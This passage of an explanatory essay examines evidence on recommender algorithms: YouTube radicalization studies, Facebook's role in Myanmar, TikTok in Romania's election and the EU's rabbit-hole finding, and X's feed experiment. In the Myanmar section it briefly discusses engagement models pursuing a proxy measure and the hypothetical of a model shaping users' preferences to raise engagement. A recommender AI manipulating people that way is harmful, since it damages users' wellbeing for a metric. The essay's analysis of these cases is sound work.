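For scale, one standard deviation of the partisan scores was 0.08, and channels scoring above 0.16 counted as far-right. The difference was small for centrists and grew by 0.002 or 0.003 for each far-right video among the person's first 60. The bots that followed recommendations didn't drift toward more extreme videos, and similar tests with far-left viewers gave similar results.

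A second experiment measured how quickly recommendations changed after a viewer stopped watching far-right videos. Bots copied a far-right viewer for either 30 or 120 videos, then switched to a centrist's history. Within about 30 videos of the switch, their sidebar recommendations looked like any centrist's, regardless of how long they had copied the far-right viewer. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones. Reissman and Gardiner's university article about the research, *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*, quotes Hosseinmardi's explanation that the sidebar depends more on the current video and the homepage more on the viewer's tastes.

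This is the best evidence against the simple rabbit-hole story because it compares the recommender with what the same person watched. An important weakness is that the real viewers had been using YouTube before the researchers recorded them, so earlier recommendations may have helped form their tastes. If YouTube had given someone a lasting appetite for far-right videos (a preference shift), the study would count that appetite as the viewer's own.

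The bots also chose videos without regard to their content, unlike real viewers. A sidebar of 30 videos can be moderate on average and still contain two extreme ones, and a viewer who wants those will click on them. The study compares following the recommender with following the viewer's own path, not with using a YouTube that had no recommender, where extreme videos might have been harder to find.

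Averages can also hide a vulnerable minority. YouTube has over 250 million users in the United States, so if recommendations radicalized one in a thousand, that would be over 250,000 people, but the average would barely change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no data from phones, scored whole channels rather than single videos, and used bots that compressed months of viewing into two or three days. The headline of the university's article about the study is therefore too strong. Hosseinmardi says in the same article that the accusations against YouTube "hold some merit".

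### What YouTube changed in 2019

The bots tested YouTube in early 2023, after staff had changed it substantially. In January 2019 the company altered the recommender to reduce the spread of "borderline" videos, which came close to breaking its rules. That June it banned videos promoting neo-Nazism and white supremacy. It also announced that it would steer people who had watched a series of conspiracy videos toward more authoritative news sources.

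YouTube claimed that its changes cut the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. If that's roughly right, the earlier recommender caused a lot of this viewing, and staff could reduce it once they decided to. Yet YouTube officials told The New York Times in 2019 that the recommender didn't steer people to extremes. They said internal tests showed that someone who watched an extreme video got more moderate suggestions on average, but they declined to share the data.

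Both claims can be true. A recommender can supply plenty of conspiracy videos to people who like them without making anyone's suggestions more extreme over time. But outsiders can't check the claim about the earlier system. As Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out, doing so would require recreating YouTube as it was before 2019. Tufekci and Cain were describing that earlier system, so the bot study can't show that they were wrong.

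### Experiments since 2025

Liu and colleagues partly avoided this problem by building a copy of YouTube's interface with recommendations more one-sided than the real ones. In their first three experiments, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose from four suggestions, up to four times. For some participants, three of the four suggestions were on the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the suggestions were evenly split.

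The one-sided suggestions changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Conservatives, for example, chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two clear shifts in opinion were 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had first seen a conservative video, both in the same experiment. A fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole idea directly by showing some people a series of increasingly extreme videos, and also found no substantial effect. The four experiments had 8,883 participants in total.

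These results make it unlikely that a short session of slanted recommendations radicalizes large numbers of people. They are much weaker evidence about someone like Cain, who watched nearly 4,000 videos in 2016, because participants watched for 23 minutes on average. Liu and colleagues also avoided topics such as white nationalism for ethical reasons, and people may be easier to persuade on less familiar issues.

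In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) studied people whose views became more extreme. They asked 1,100 Americans in August 2021, and again a year later, whether they would support groups that broke the law or used violence for causes they believed in. They then compared the viewing of 52 people who had become markedly more willing to do so with that of 286 whose answers had stayed about the same. The 52 watched videos with 7% more angry language and 13% more grievance language than the videos the 286 watched.

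This group's most-watched channels used about 40% more angry language than the comparison channels. But 70% of the group's channels were news channels, including CNN, MSNBC and Fox, compared with 34% of the comparison channels. Much of the difference in angry language may therefore reflect the difference between news and entertainment.

Chandio and Nithyanand also found that more anger in these channels' new videos predicted more anger in what the group watched over the next three days, and vice versa. For most other kinds of language that showed a link in this group, changes in the videos came before changes in viewing. This fits the idea that creators and audiences influence each other, with creators usually leading. But it doesn't establish causation, because a news event such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine could have driven both. The researchers also reported whichever time lag gave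 the strongest result, which makes chance findings more likely. They had no record of what YouTube recommended, so they couldn't measure how much the recommender contributed.

Evidence from outside YouTube suggests that ranking can worsen extremism in some settings. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports simulations and experiments with hundreds of people, in which the rankings changed as participants used them. A popularity ranking can use simple click counts, so such an effect may not require a trained model.

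## Facebook in Myanmar: an algorithm said to have decided

The most serious accusation against a recommendation algorithm concerns Myanmar. In 2016 and 2017 the country's army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. For years before, soldiers, monks and ordinary users had spread hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook. In *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, the historian Yuval Noah Harari holds Facebook's algorithms partly responsible and treats the episode as an early case of machines acting as agents.

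### Harari's argument

In 2018 Facebook admitted that it hadn't done enough to stop people from using its platform to "foment division and incite offline violence". In a passage reproduced in the Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook’s Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar*, Harari objects that this admission puts most of the responsibility on users and ignores "the problematic acts committed by Facebook's own algorithms". He compares the algorithms to newspaper editors rather than printing presses, because they selected what went to the top of people's feeds and which groups to recommend.

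Harari contrasts two Buddhist clerics. Wirathu, a monk, preached hatred of Muslims, and Facebook recommended his posts to hundreds of thousands of people. Vithuddha, an abbot, sheltered more than 800 Muslims in his monastery and told a mob that it would have to kill him too. Harari writes that the algorithms were free to promote preaching like Vithuddha's, or even cooking lessons, but "they decided to spread hate-filled conspiracy theories".

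Harari explained the wider point to Nathan Gardels in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his book. He said that people decide what a printing press prints, but an AI makes decisions itself, so it is an agent and not a tool. Facebook's managers told the algorithms to raise engagement. Nobody told the algorithms to spread hatred, and Harari called the result "unexpected and unanticipated".

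Harari's claim about blame is fairly modest. He argues in the book that even if AI deserved only 1% of the blame, this would still be the first ethnic cleansing that was partly the fault of a nonhuman intelligence. Some readers have drawn a much stronger conclusion. The Tasmanian Times review *'Nexus', by Yuval Noah Harari* grants that hate-mongers wrote the posts but concludes that "it was the algorithm – dumb AI – that caused the slaughter".

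### The people in the chain

Much of the material came from the military. In November 2026 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2017. *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?* (Solomon, 2026) reports that the court examined a network of 43 Facebook pages that the military ran or had links to. The page of the commander-in-chief's office alone had about 2.9 million followers. Between July and December 2017, 36 of the pages published over 10,000 pieces of hate speech, or more than 50 a day, describing the Rohingya as animals and as a threat to Buddhism.

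Part of the operation was covert. The New York Times reported in 2018 that as many as 700 people worked on it, and that they set up pages about pop stars and models to collect followers before using the pages for propaganda. According to The Ethics Centre, an Australian organization, the government had sent officers to Russia to learn the techniques. The organizers coordinated this campaign for their own reasons.

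Preachers such as Wirathu also spread hatred on Facebook, and many ordinary users joined in. One man quoted by Fortune (2022) remembered "very nationalist types" stirring it up, and people who had been on good terms with Rohingya turning against them.

Facebook's executives decided how quickly to expand in Myanmar and how many people to hire for it. The number of users there grew from 2 million in 2014 to 30 million in 2017, according to American Scientist's *Technology has Social Consequences* (2018). In 2016 the company made a deal with the state-owned telephone operator that let people use Facebook without using their data allowance. The Ethics Centre cites a Guardian report that Facebook had just two moderators who spoke Burmese, which would be one for every million users even at the 2014 user count.

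Users also had trouble helping the moderators. Rohingya refugees who sued Meta in the United States allege that people could post in Burmese but could report a post only through an English interface. The allegation appears in the federal appeals court's ruling in their case, *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (9th Cir. 2026).

Executives also had plenty of warning. Erin Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part II* describes years of appeals from Burmese and Western experts, digital rights advocates, people in the technology industry and even Myanmar's government. Waves of communal violence in 2012 and 2014 made the warnings more credible, and in 2014 the authorities temporarily blocked Facebook. People often attribute what followed to inexperienced Burmese users, but in *Meta in Myanmar, Part IV*, Kissane thinks Meta was also "dangerously naive" and worked hard to stay that way. Her four-part investigation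 synthesizes other people's reporting and research, and she says she is not a scholar of Burmese history.

A United Nations fact-finding mission also investigated. Its lead investigator said that Facebook had played a "determining role", a phrase Kissane quotes near the start of her series, in *Meta in Myanmar, Part I*. In its 2018 report, the mission called Facebook "a useful instrument" for people seeking to spread hate. Harari rejects this description of Facebook as a tool in someone's hands.

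### What the ranking added

Harari is right that an apology for weak moderation leaves out the recommender's role in promoting posts. Engineers had built a feed that ranked posts by engagement, and it promoted Wirathu's posts without anyone at Facebook picking them out, on a scale that no staff of editors could have matched.

Amnesty International's *The social atrocity* (2022) makes the most detailed case for the algorithm's influence. It concludes that Meta's algorithms "proactively amplified and promoted" content that incited violence. Amnesty relied heavily on the documents that Frances Haugen leaked. These describe how features such as the News Feed, group recommendations and resharing promote divisive material in general, and Amnesty applies them to Myanmar. The report also covers the human campaign, in a section on the military's active role.

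Amnesty also cites a finding that over 70% of the views of one of Wirathu's videos came from people to whom Facebook had suggested it after they played a different video. These people hadn't gone looking for Wirathu, so the suggestions clearly mattered. But the figure doesn't show how many of them would have come across the video anyway, or whether a simple rule, such as suggesting whatever was popular, would have picked it without a trained model's predictions.

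The Ninth Circuit illustrates the refugees' theory of how ranking did harm with an invented example:

1. A user posts a recipe for a Rohingya fish curry, and then a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy against Buddhists.
2. Angry nationalists like and share the second post and argue in the comments.
3. Because of this activity, the recommender shows the post to more people, who react in turn.
4. The user notices the response and writes more conspiracy stories and fewer recipes.

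The recommender carries out step 3 of this loop, which doesn't require a trained model. Putting the posts with the most likes and comments first would have much the same effect. The refugees' case concerns a ranking system that Facebook introduced in 2009, which the court called "rudimentary" compared with the machine learning in an earlier case. But Judge Marsha Berzon pointed out that the complaint also describes recommendations based on each user's interests. Facebook was using trained models by 2016, and they may have found receptive readers for anti-Rohingya posts better than a simple count could. No published test shows how much difference this made in Myanmar.

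The comparison with a chronological feed is just as uncertain. A page with 2.9 million followers would reach a lot of people in any feed, and a chronological one favors pages that post often, as the military's did. Ranking probably mattered more for spreading posts to people who didn't already follow these pages. The points that Facebook gave to comments and reactions in its January 2018 redesign can't have contributed to the worst of the violence, which had already happened.

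### Whether "decided" adds anything

People say that a chess program decided to give up a bishop, and nobody is misled. "Decided" is accurate in the same sense for Facebook's feed, since the software selected some posts over others and no person reviewed the selection. "Ranked by predicted engagement" conveys this too, but it also identifies the basis for the selection, which leads to the question of who chose that basis.

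Harari's stronger wording, that the algorithms "could have chosen" sermons on compassion, is harder to defend. A feed that ranks by engagement puts a sermon first only if its expected engagement is highest, and nothing in the calculation measured compassion. Vithuddha could have outranked Wirathu only if users had reacted differently or Facebook's staff had changed the score, so they were the people who could have chosen otherwise.

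The comparison with editors fails at the same point. An editor who prints a call for violence could have read it, understood it and refused to print it. Facebook's ranking system used data on how people responded to a post, but it wasn't designed to judge whether the post would get someone killed. Facebook assigned that judgment to its moderators but hired very few who could read Burmese.

Harari has a better case when he says that the algorithms "discovered" the link between hatred and engagement. Nobody had to program the link in, as with the model that predicted resharing. Three years before *Nexus*, Karen Hao made a similar point in *Facebook's AI algorithms make misinformation & hate speech hard to uproot* (2021), writing that models that maximize engagement favor controversy and extremism because "people just like outrageous stuff". This is a limited kind of machine proxy pursuit. The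 software found which posts raised the measure, but people had chosen the measure and the policy of promoting whatever raised it.

The case would be different if a model had learned to make people more hateful, and so easier to engage later, by showing them hateful posts. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar argument about recommenders, but there is no evidence from Myanmar that this happened.

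The word "unanticipated" also fits the early years better than the later ones. Perhaps nobody at Facebook foresaw in 2011 what ranking by engagement would do in Myanmar, but by 2017 the company had received about five years of warnings. Amnesty International says that Meta "knew or should have known" what its systems were doing, and it is easier to prove that Meta should have known than that it knew. Harari is probably right that Mark Zuckerberg never meant to spread hatred, but managers left the system in place after the warnings.

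The argument is therefore about the remaining 1% of the blame. Ranking may well have caused more than 1% of the harm, but that doesn't put it at fault. A worn brake can be the main cause of a crash, yet the blame still goes to whoever skipped the repair. Harari's argument requires that a ranking system can be at fault, and its contribution to the harm doesn't establish that. In his prologue, he criticizes the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom won't stop fetching water, because it encourages people to "abdicate responsibility" and wait for a sorcerer to save them. Saying that an algorithm decides for itself gives a company's managers a similar way to avoid responsibility.

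In *Attributing Responsibility to Big Tech for Mass Atrocity*, the philosopher Juan Espíndola treats the ranking as a cause of harm but blames Meta rather than the software. He argues that Meta's business model depends on capturing attention and creates conditions in which manipulative users do better than others, so Meta is unlike a megaphone maker whose customers shout abuse. He concludes that Meta is a "co-creator" of toxic speech, and that a company can deserve blame for promoting such speech even when the harm is a side effect of seeking profit. "Co-creator" seems too strong for the officers' posts, which the military had its own reasons to write. It better fits users who posted more hatred because it brought them likes.

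### The court cases

The ICJ treated the posts as acts of the people who wrote them. It found genocide by nine votes to six, and counted the military's hate campaign, including its use of Facebook, as circumstantial evidence of the state's intent. By fourteen votes to one, it rejected a separate claim that the posts were direct and public incitement to genocide. The posts encouraged hatred and violence, but the judges weren't satisfied that the writers had specifically meant to destroy the Rohingya or had directly called for genocide.

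Meta wasn't a party to the case, and the court had no power to rule on its conduct. The day before the judgment, the Myanmar Internet Project's *Ahead of the ICJ Judgement* (2026) criticized platforms for "failing to prevent organized hate", which attributes the harm partly to the companies and partly to the people who organized the hate.

The plaintiffs in the American lawsuit sought at least $150 billion from Meta. A district judge dismissed the case because they had sued in 2021, after a two-year time limit expired. On April 28, 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason. Section 230, a 1996 law, bars claims that treat an online company as the publisher of what other people post, and the court had already ruled that recommending posts counts as publishing. The plaintiffs suggested that the algorithm's selection was Meta's own message, which could have put their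 claims outside Section 230, but the judges held that precedent ruled this out.

Harari and the Ninth Circuit both compare ranking posts to publishing a newspaper. But the court treats choosing posts as Meta's own conduct, and Meta won because the law protects that conduct.

Focusing on the algorithm may have weakened the plaintiffs' case. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit had held that Section 230 doesn't block every claim about a platform's tools for reporting posts. The refugees had such a claim, about the English-only reporting interface, but their lawyers mentioned it once in their opening brief and dropped it from their reply. The court ruled that they had forfeited it.

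All three judges said that their court had stretched Section 230 too far. Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, argued that a recommendation is the company's own message whether an algorithm produces it or someone makes it "by hand". The law professor Eric Goldman (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* that the panel didn't need to discuss Section 230, since it could have ruled on the time limit alone. Two of the plaintiffs then asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. Meta opposed the request in June 2026 (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

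## TikTok in Europe: Romania's annulled election and the 2026 finding on its recommender

Myanmar's army ran a coordinated campaign on Facebook. In such campaigns, accounts or paid posters act together to make a recommender spread their material. In 2024 Romanian officials suspected that a similar campaign on TikTok had helped a little-known candidate win the first round of a presidential election, and a court annulled the result. In 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, alleged that TikTok's recommender harmed vulnerable people by showing them one distressing video after another, which can happen without a coordinated campaign.

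### The first round and the annulment

On November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, came first with about 23% of the vote. Polls had put him in single digits a few weeks earlier, and he declared that he had spent nothing on his campaign. He was due to face the centrist Elena Lasconi in a runoff on December 8.

Four days after the vote, Romania's national defense council said one candidate had gained massive exposure because TikTok hadn't labeled him as a politician. President Klaus Iohannis then declassified intelligence files on the campaign, and on December 6 the Constitutional Court annulled the first round and canceled the runoff. The judges objected to undeclared campaign money and the hidden use of digital technology. They also wrote that one candidate had benefited from abusive exploitation of social media algorithms. This wording implies that somebody exploited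 the algorithms, but the judges didn't say who.

Journalists have named several culprits. The Wall Street Journal's headline on the annulment mentioned Russian influence, while the BBC's headline in April 2025 referred to "the TikTokers accused of triggering an election scandal". Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) attributes the interference to TikTok in its title, but the article describes a network of accounts promoting Georgescu through an outside provider.

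### Who ran the campaign

The declassified files describe a deliberate effort to promote Georgescu on TikTok. About 25,000 accounts supporting him became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and nearly 800 of them had existed since 2016 with little activity. The operator of one account paid $381,000 within a month to TikTok users who promoted him. Volunteers received instructions on Telegram about what to post.

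Of these tactics, only the fake accounts invent supporters. Instructing volunteers is ordinary campaigning, even if they all post the same thing. Secretly paying influencers can break election rules, but the influencers are real people with real audiences. The files don't establish that one organizer was behind everything.

Romania's intelligence services saw similarities between this operation and Russian ones in neighboring countries, but the BBC reported in April 2025 that the authorities still hadn't provided concrete evidence of Russian interference.

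The BBC also reported, citing Romania's tax authority, that the center-right National Liberal Party had paid for a TikTok campaign that officials had linked to Russia. The campaign's influencers described an ideal president without naming anyone, and many commenters supplied Georgescu's name. The party had its own candidate in the race, so it probably didn't mean to help Georgescu. Either the message was vague enough for his supporters to take over, or someone involved redirected the campaign.

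### TikTok's statements and the House report

TikTok privately told European officials that it had found no Russian operation. The Republican staff of the US House Judiciary Committee made these statements public on February 3, 2026, in their report *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II*. The staff had obtained the documents by subpoena and used them to argue that the European Commission censors political speech.

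On December 7, 2024, the day after the annulment, TikTok wrote that it had neither found nor received any evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts tied to Georgescu's campaign. Six days later it told the Commission about three covert influence operations it had detected during the election period, none of them run from Russia. Only one promoted Georgescu, and it operated from Romania and had fewer than 2,000 followers.

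TikTok can see account data that outsiders can't, so its failure to find a Russian network is some evidence that none existed. But TikTok also had a reason to say it hadn't missed anything, since the Commission was already asking about its safeguards. President Nicușor Dan, who won the rerun, made a similar objection. Năstase (2026), in *Nicusor Dan*, quotes him saying that the report's references to Romania "only partially reflect the response of a single private company".

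The committee's staff also overreach when they write that another Romanian party had funded "the alleged Russian interference campaign". The reports about the National Liberals concern one group of influencers, but the intelligence files also described other payments and thousands of accounts.

TikTok has since disclosed a network of roughly the size it had said it couldn't find. According to Romania Insider, TikTok reported in 2025 that 27,217 accounts had posted large numbers of comments promoting Georgescu and AUR, a nationalist party. The accounts operated through a fake engagement provider, a business that sells activity such as comments and likes.

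This makes TikTok's December 7 statement look incomplete, but it doesn't confirm the intelligence files. Romania Insider dates the network's activity to December 2024, which, if correct, was too late to affect the first round. Such a provider can also work for anyone who pays, so the discovery doesn't show who the customer was.

More than two million people voted for Georgescu, and none of this evidence shows that those voters were fake. Many were angry at the two large parties that had been governing together. The authorities barred him from the May 2025 rerun, and AUR's leader, George Simion, ran with his support. Simion won about 41% in the first round before losing to Dan. Some of those votes may have been a protest against the annulment, but a result that large suggests real demand for a candidate like Georgescu.

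### Whether the recommender multiplied it

A campaign can start the loop that the Rohingya refugees alleged on Facebook, in which activity brings a post more viewers, who react in turn, by paying influencers, instructing volunteers or buying comments. The recommender plays an especially large part in this on TikTok because the main feed, called For You, draws heavily on accounts that the user doesn't follow. An account with few followers can therefore reach a large audience if the recommender promotes its videos, so the figure of fewer than 2,000 followers is weaker evidence of a small effect than the House committee's staff suggest.

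But it's unclear how far this happened. The evidence about accounts and payments shows what people put into the recommender, but doesn't show how many additional views resulted. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many people saw Georgescu's videos through recommendations, and how the videos would have done without the bought activity. Genuine viewers may have watched the videos to the end and shared them, in which case the recommender would have promoted them anyway.

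A flood of comments might have promoted Georgescu's videos even without a trained model, since a simple list of the most-discussed videos would also have rewarded it. The model could have helped by identifying the viewers most likely to respond to him, but no public test has isolated that effect. The Romanian case is therefore good evidence that people try to exploit recommenders, but it offers little evidence that a recommender produced a political strategy by itself.

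### What TikTok's staff did

TikTok denied giving Georgescu special treatment. But it prohibits paid political promotion, and its staff had seen signs of it. In a briefing on November 28, 2024, after the first round of voting, they told Romania's media regulator about "suspicious activity around potentially undisclosed paid political promotion videos" related to Georgescu. The briefing doesn't establish when TikTok first noticed the videos, but it suggests that TikTok's checks hadn't stopped them in time.

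TikTok also had good reason not to remove everything that Romanian officials wanted removed. It told the Commission that in one request, officials objected to content because it was "disrespectful and insults the PSD party", a member of the governing coalition. Between the first round and the annulment, regulators demanded that TikTok remove all material containing images of Georgescu. TikTok refused to take down private citizens' posts supporting him, but after a court order it blocked certain videos within Romania for breaking rules on campaign finance transparency.

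Those decisions had little to do with ranking. Staff had to decide which accounts belonged to politicians, which videos were secret advertisements, and which official demands were legitimate. A company can err by doing too little or too much, so it can cause harm by failing to label paid videos and still be right to refuse to delete ordinary political speech.

The Commission opened a formal case on December 17, 2024. It covers TikTok's policies on political advertising and how the company manages the risk of coordinated manipulation of its recommender. The House committee's staff describe the case as an investigation into TikTok's failure to "aggressively censor content". According to bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*, the Commission has repeatedly defended the law behind the case as a way to deal with illegal content and disinformation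 while protecting free expression.

In January 2026, more than a year later, the Commission told Vlad Voiculescu and Dan Barna, two Romanian members of the European Parliament, that it was still "collecting facts and data from all parties involved". They called its reaction "unacceptably slow". TikTok had meanwhile improved how it detects and labels political accounts, and had announced a team of 120 experts for Romanian elections. The Commission has since issued findings against TikTok in February, July and November 2026, but none concerns the Romanian election.

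### What the Digital Services Act requires

These cases rest on the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that puts special duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires such a platform to assess the risks its service creates and whether its recommender's design contributes to them. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The maximum fine for a breach is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

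The law therefore lets regulators ask whether the company examined what its recommender does and responded adequately. These are questions about people's conduct, so regulators don't have to decide whether an algorithm is an agent. The questions also apply to harms that nobody intended, since a company has to look for those too.

The DSA also gives users a right to a feed that isn't based on profiling them. Only 0.2% of TikTok users use it, according to a European official cited in Newsring's *TikTok riscă amendă de 6% din cifra de afaceri pentru practici periculoase* (2026). Some may prefer the personalized feed, but others may not know there is an alternative, so the low figure doesn't show that users are content with what they get.

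### The finding of November 6, 2026

On November 6, the Commission announced that it had preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the DSA for the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommender. Its summary, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, names both the system and the company. The Commission wrote that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more the "feed algorithm recommends similar content", and then called this a "design" that can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

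The legal accusations are against TikTok alone. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the full press release, which contains two:

- TikTok didn't adequately assess how its recommender may lead users into rabbit holes.
- TikTok didn't put in place proportionate, reasonable and effective measures against this.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also began with the system, saying that "the algorithm serves more of the same" whenever someone scrolls or likes a video. She then said that the DSA makes platforms responsible for addressing the negative effects. Someone who read only the first half of her statement could think the Commission was blaming software.

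The Commission also uses "rabbit hole" to mean repetition, whereas researchers studying YouTube mostly looked for a drift toward more extreme videos. A user who sees a hundred equally mild videos about dieting could be in a rabbit hole in the Commission's sense. According to Newsring, an official said the investigation concentrated on mental health because the evidence was strongest there, so the finding doesn't support claims about radicalization.

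### The evidence behind it

Investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that they deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as those in the trends "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". Officials argued that such videos can look harmless one at a time but do damage through repetition.

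An official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That's reasonable for a claim about the whole recommender. But officials are keeping their test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so outsiders can't yet check the results.

The published descriptions also cover exposure more than injury. Psychologists can judge that a long run of videos about self-harm is likely to hurt a depressed teenager, but that judgment doesn't measure how many teenagers have been hurt. The Commission may not need that number, because it accuses TikTok of neglecting a risk. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (2026), Lisa Dittmer of Amnesty International describes testimony from young people and bereaved parents who said that the feed had worsened teenagers' depression and self-harm. This testimony is some evidence of actual harm, but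 it doesn't show how often such harm occurs.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment. In the assessment, TikTok acknowledged that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm well-being even when each video follows the rules. For adults, it attributed the risk to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform", which emphasizes users rather than the feed.

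TikTok rated the risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. But those ratings covered a broad category that also included dangerous challenges and excessive use. TikTok supported the lower rating partly with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules. As Isola points out, those figures don't cover repeated videos that are allowed to stay up.

### Safeguards that TikTok chose and tested

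The Commission acknowledged that TikTok had taken some measures, but it considers them ineffective:

| Measure | Purpose | The Commission's preliminary view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Dispersion" models | Break up runs of similar videos | Similar videos still appear too often |
| "Not interested" button | Let users ask for less of something | Stops working after a while |
| Refreshing the feed | Start the recommendations afresh | Helps only briefly |

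According to the Commission, the "Not interested" button fails because the recommender gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something. Viewing time is a proxy for what people want to see, but someone may be unable to look away from a video that makes them miserable. When they then press the button, they tell TikTok directly what they want, and TikTok gives that less weight than their viewing time.

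The trained model probably matters more here than it did in Myanmar, because this harm depends on matching videos to particular users. But a fairly simple rule could do some of that matching by showing each user more of the topic they had watched longest. People at TikTok also chose to use viewing time, decided how much it counts, and set how much repetition the dispersion models allow. TikTok doesn't disclose that amount in its risk assessment, where it says only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

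TikTok also withheld some safeguards from part of its audience. Martin cites a Bloomberg report about an internal TikTok review concerning Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American who killed himself in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He belonged to a control group of about 10% of users who didn't receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Companies need control groups to learn whether a change works, and no one can know whether these changes would have saved him. But staff, not the recommender, decided to run the test and chose who would go without the protection.

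### TikTok's reply and what happens next

TikTok rejected the November finding. A spokesperson said the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented the platform's architecture, and added that TikTok gives users "direct and intuitive control". In the public reply, the spokesperson didn't identify which statements were wrong. In February, the Commission had objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalized recommender as addictive. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that TikTok called those findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

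The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, rely more on what users explicitly ask for, make the controls easier to find, and test the recommender regularly. TikTok's staff could decide to do all of this without waiting for a better model. The changes could cost the company money if people spend less time on a feed based more on their stated wishes. Officials seem to accept this, since one told journalists that the investigation was "addressing a business model".

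TikTok can now inspect the evidence and respond in writing. *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the decision has no fixed deadline and that the Commission says it would rather fix the problem than impose a fine. In September 2026 the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired that provision.

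## X's feed: a measured effect and an owner who intervenes

Researchers have measured how X's feed affected people's opinions, whereas the Commission's case against TikTok rests mostly on what people saw in their feeds. The X experiment is the strongest evidence from any of these platforms that a recommender can change users' politics. But X's owner, Elon Musk, has reportedly ordered engineers to promote his own posts, which makes it harder to tell how much of the effect comes from the trained model.

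### Seven weeks on one feed or the other

X lets users choose between two feeds. The default, "For you", ranks posts and adds some from accounts the user doesn't follow. "Following" shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without X's help, published in Nature as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed surveys before and after.

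About three quarters of these people already used the algorithmic feed, while the rest had chosen the chronological one. The random assignment therefore produced two experiments, one that switched the algorithm on for people who had it off and one that did the reverse. These are the averages at the end:

| | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Switched to chronological |
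| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of policy priorities that Republicans favor | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account on X | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. It raised the share of Republican-favored priorities, such as immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. On measures that combine several questions, the shifts were 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary). These effects are small, but the experiment lasted only seven weeks, and many people use X for years.

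The algorithm had no significant effect on which party people identified with or on how much more warmly they felt toward their own party than the other. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that opinions on current issues change more easily than political identities.

The estimates of the political effects are imprecise because they come from the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed. For all the political questions combined, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Republicans and independents seem to account for most of it, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

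Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts were 3% more common. Political activists appeared 27% more often and news organizations 58% less often. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the other feed.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) found a similar tilt in a later audit, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. In November 2024, they ran 1,120 accounts on X, using language models to play users with various political views. The algorithmic feed showed both left- and right-leaning accounts more right-leaning content than the chronological feed did. It also showed right-leaning accounts less left-leaning content.

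### Why switching the algorithm off didn't reverse the effect

People who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one ended up with about the same opinions as those who stayed on it. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (2026) that this asymmetry was the team's most striking finding, and that they hadn't expected the effects to be "so clearly one-directional".

Gauthier and colleagues explain it by the accounts people follow:

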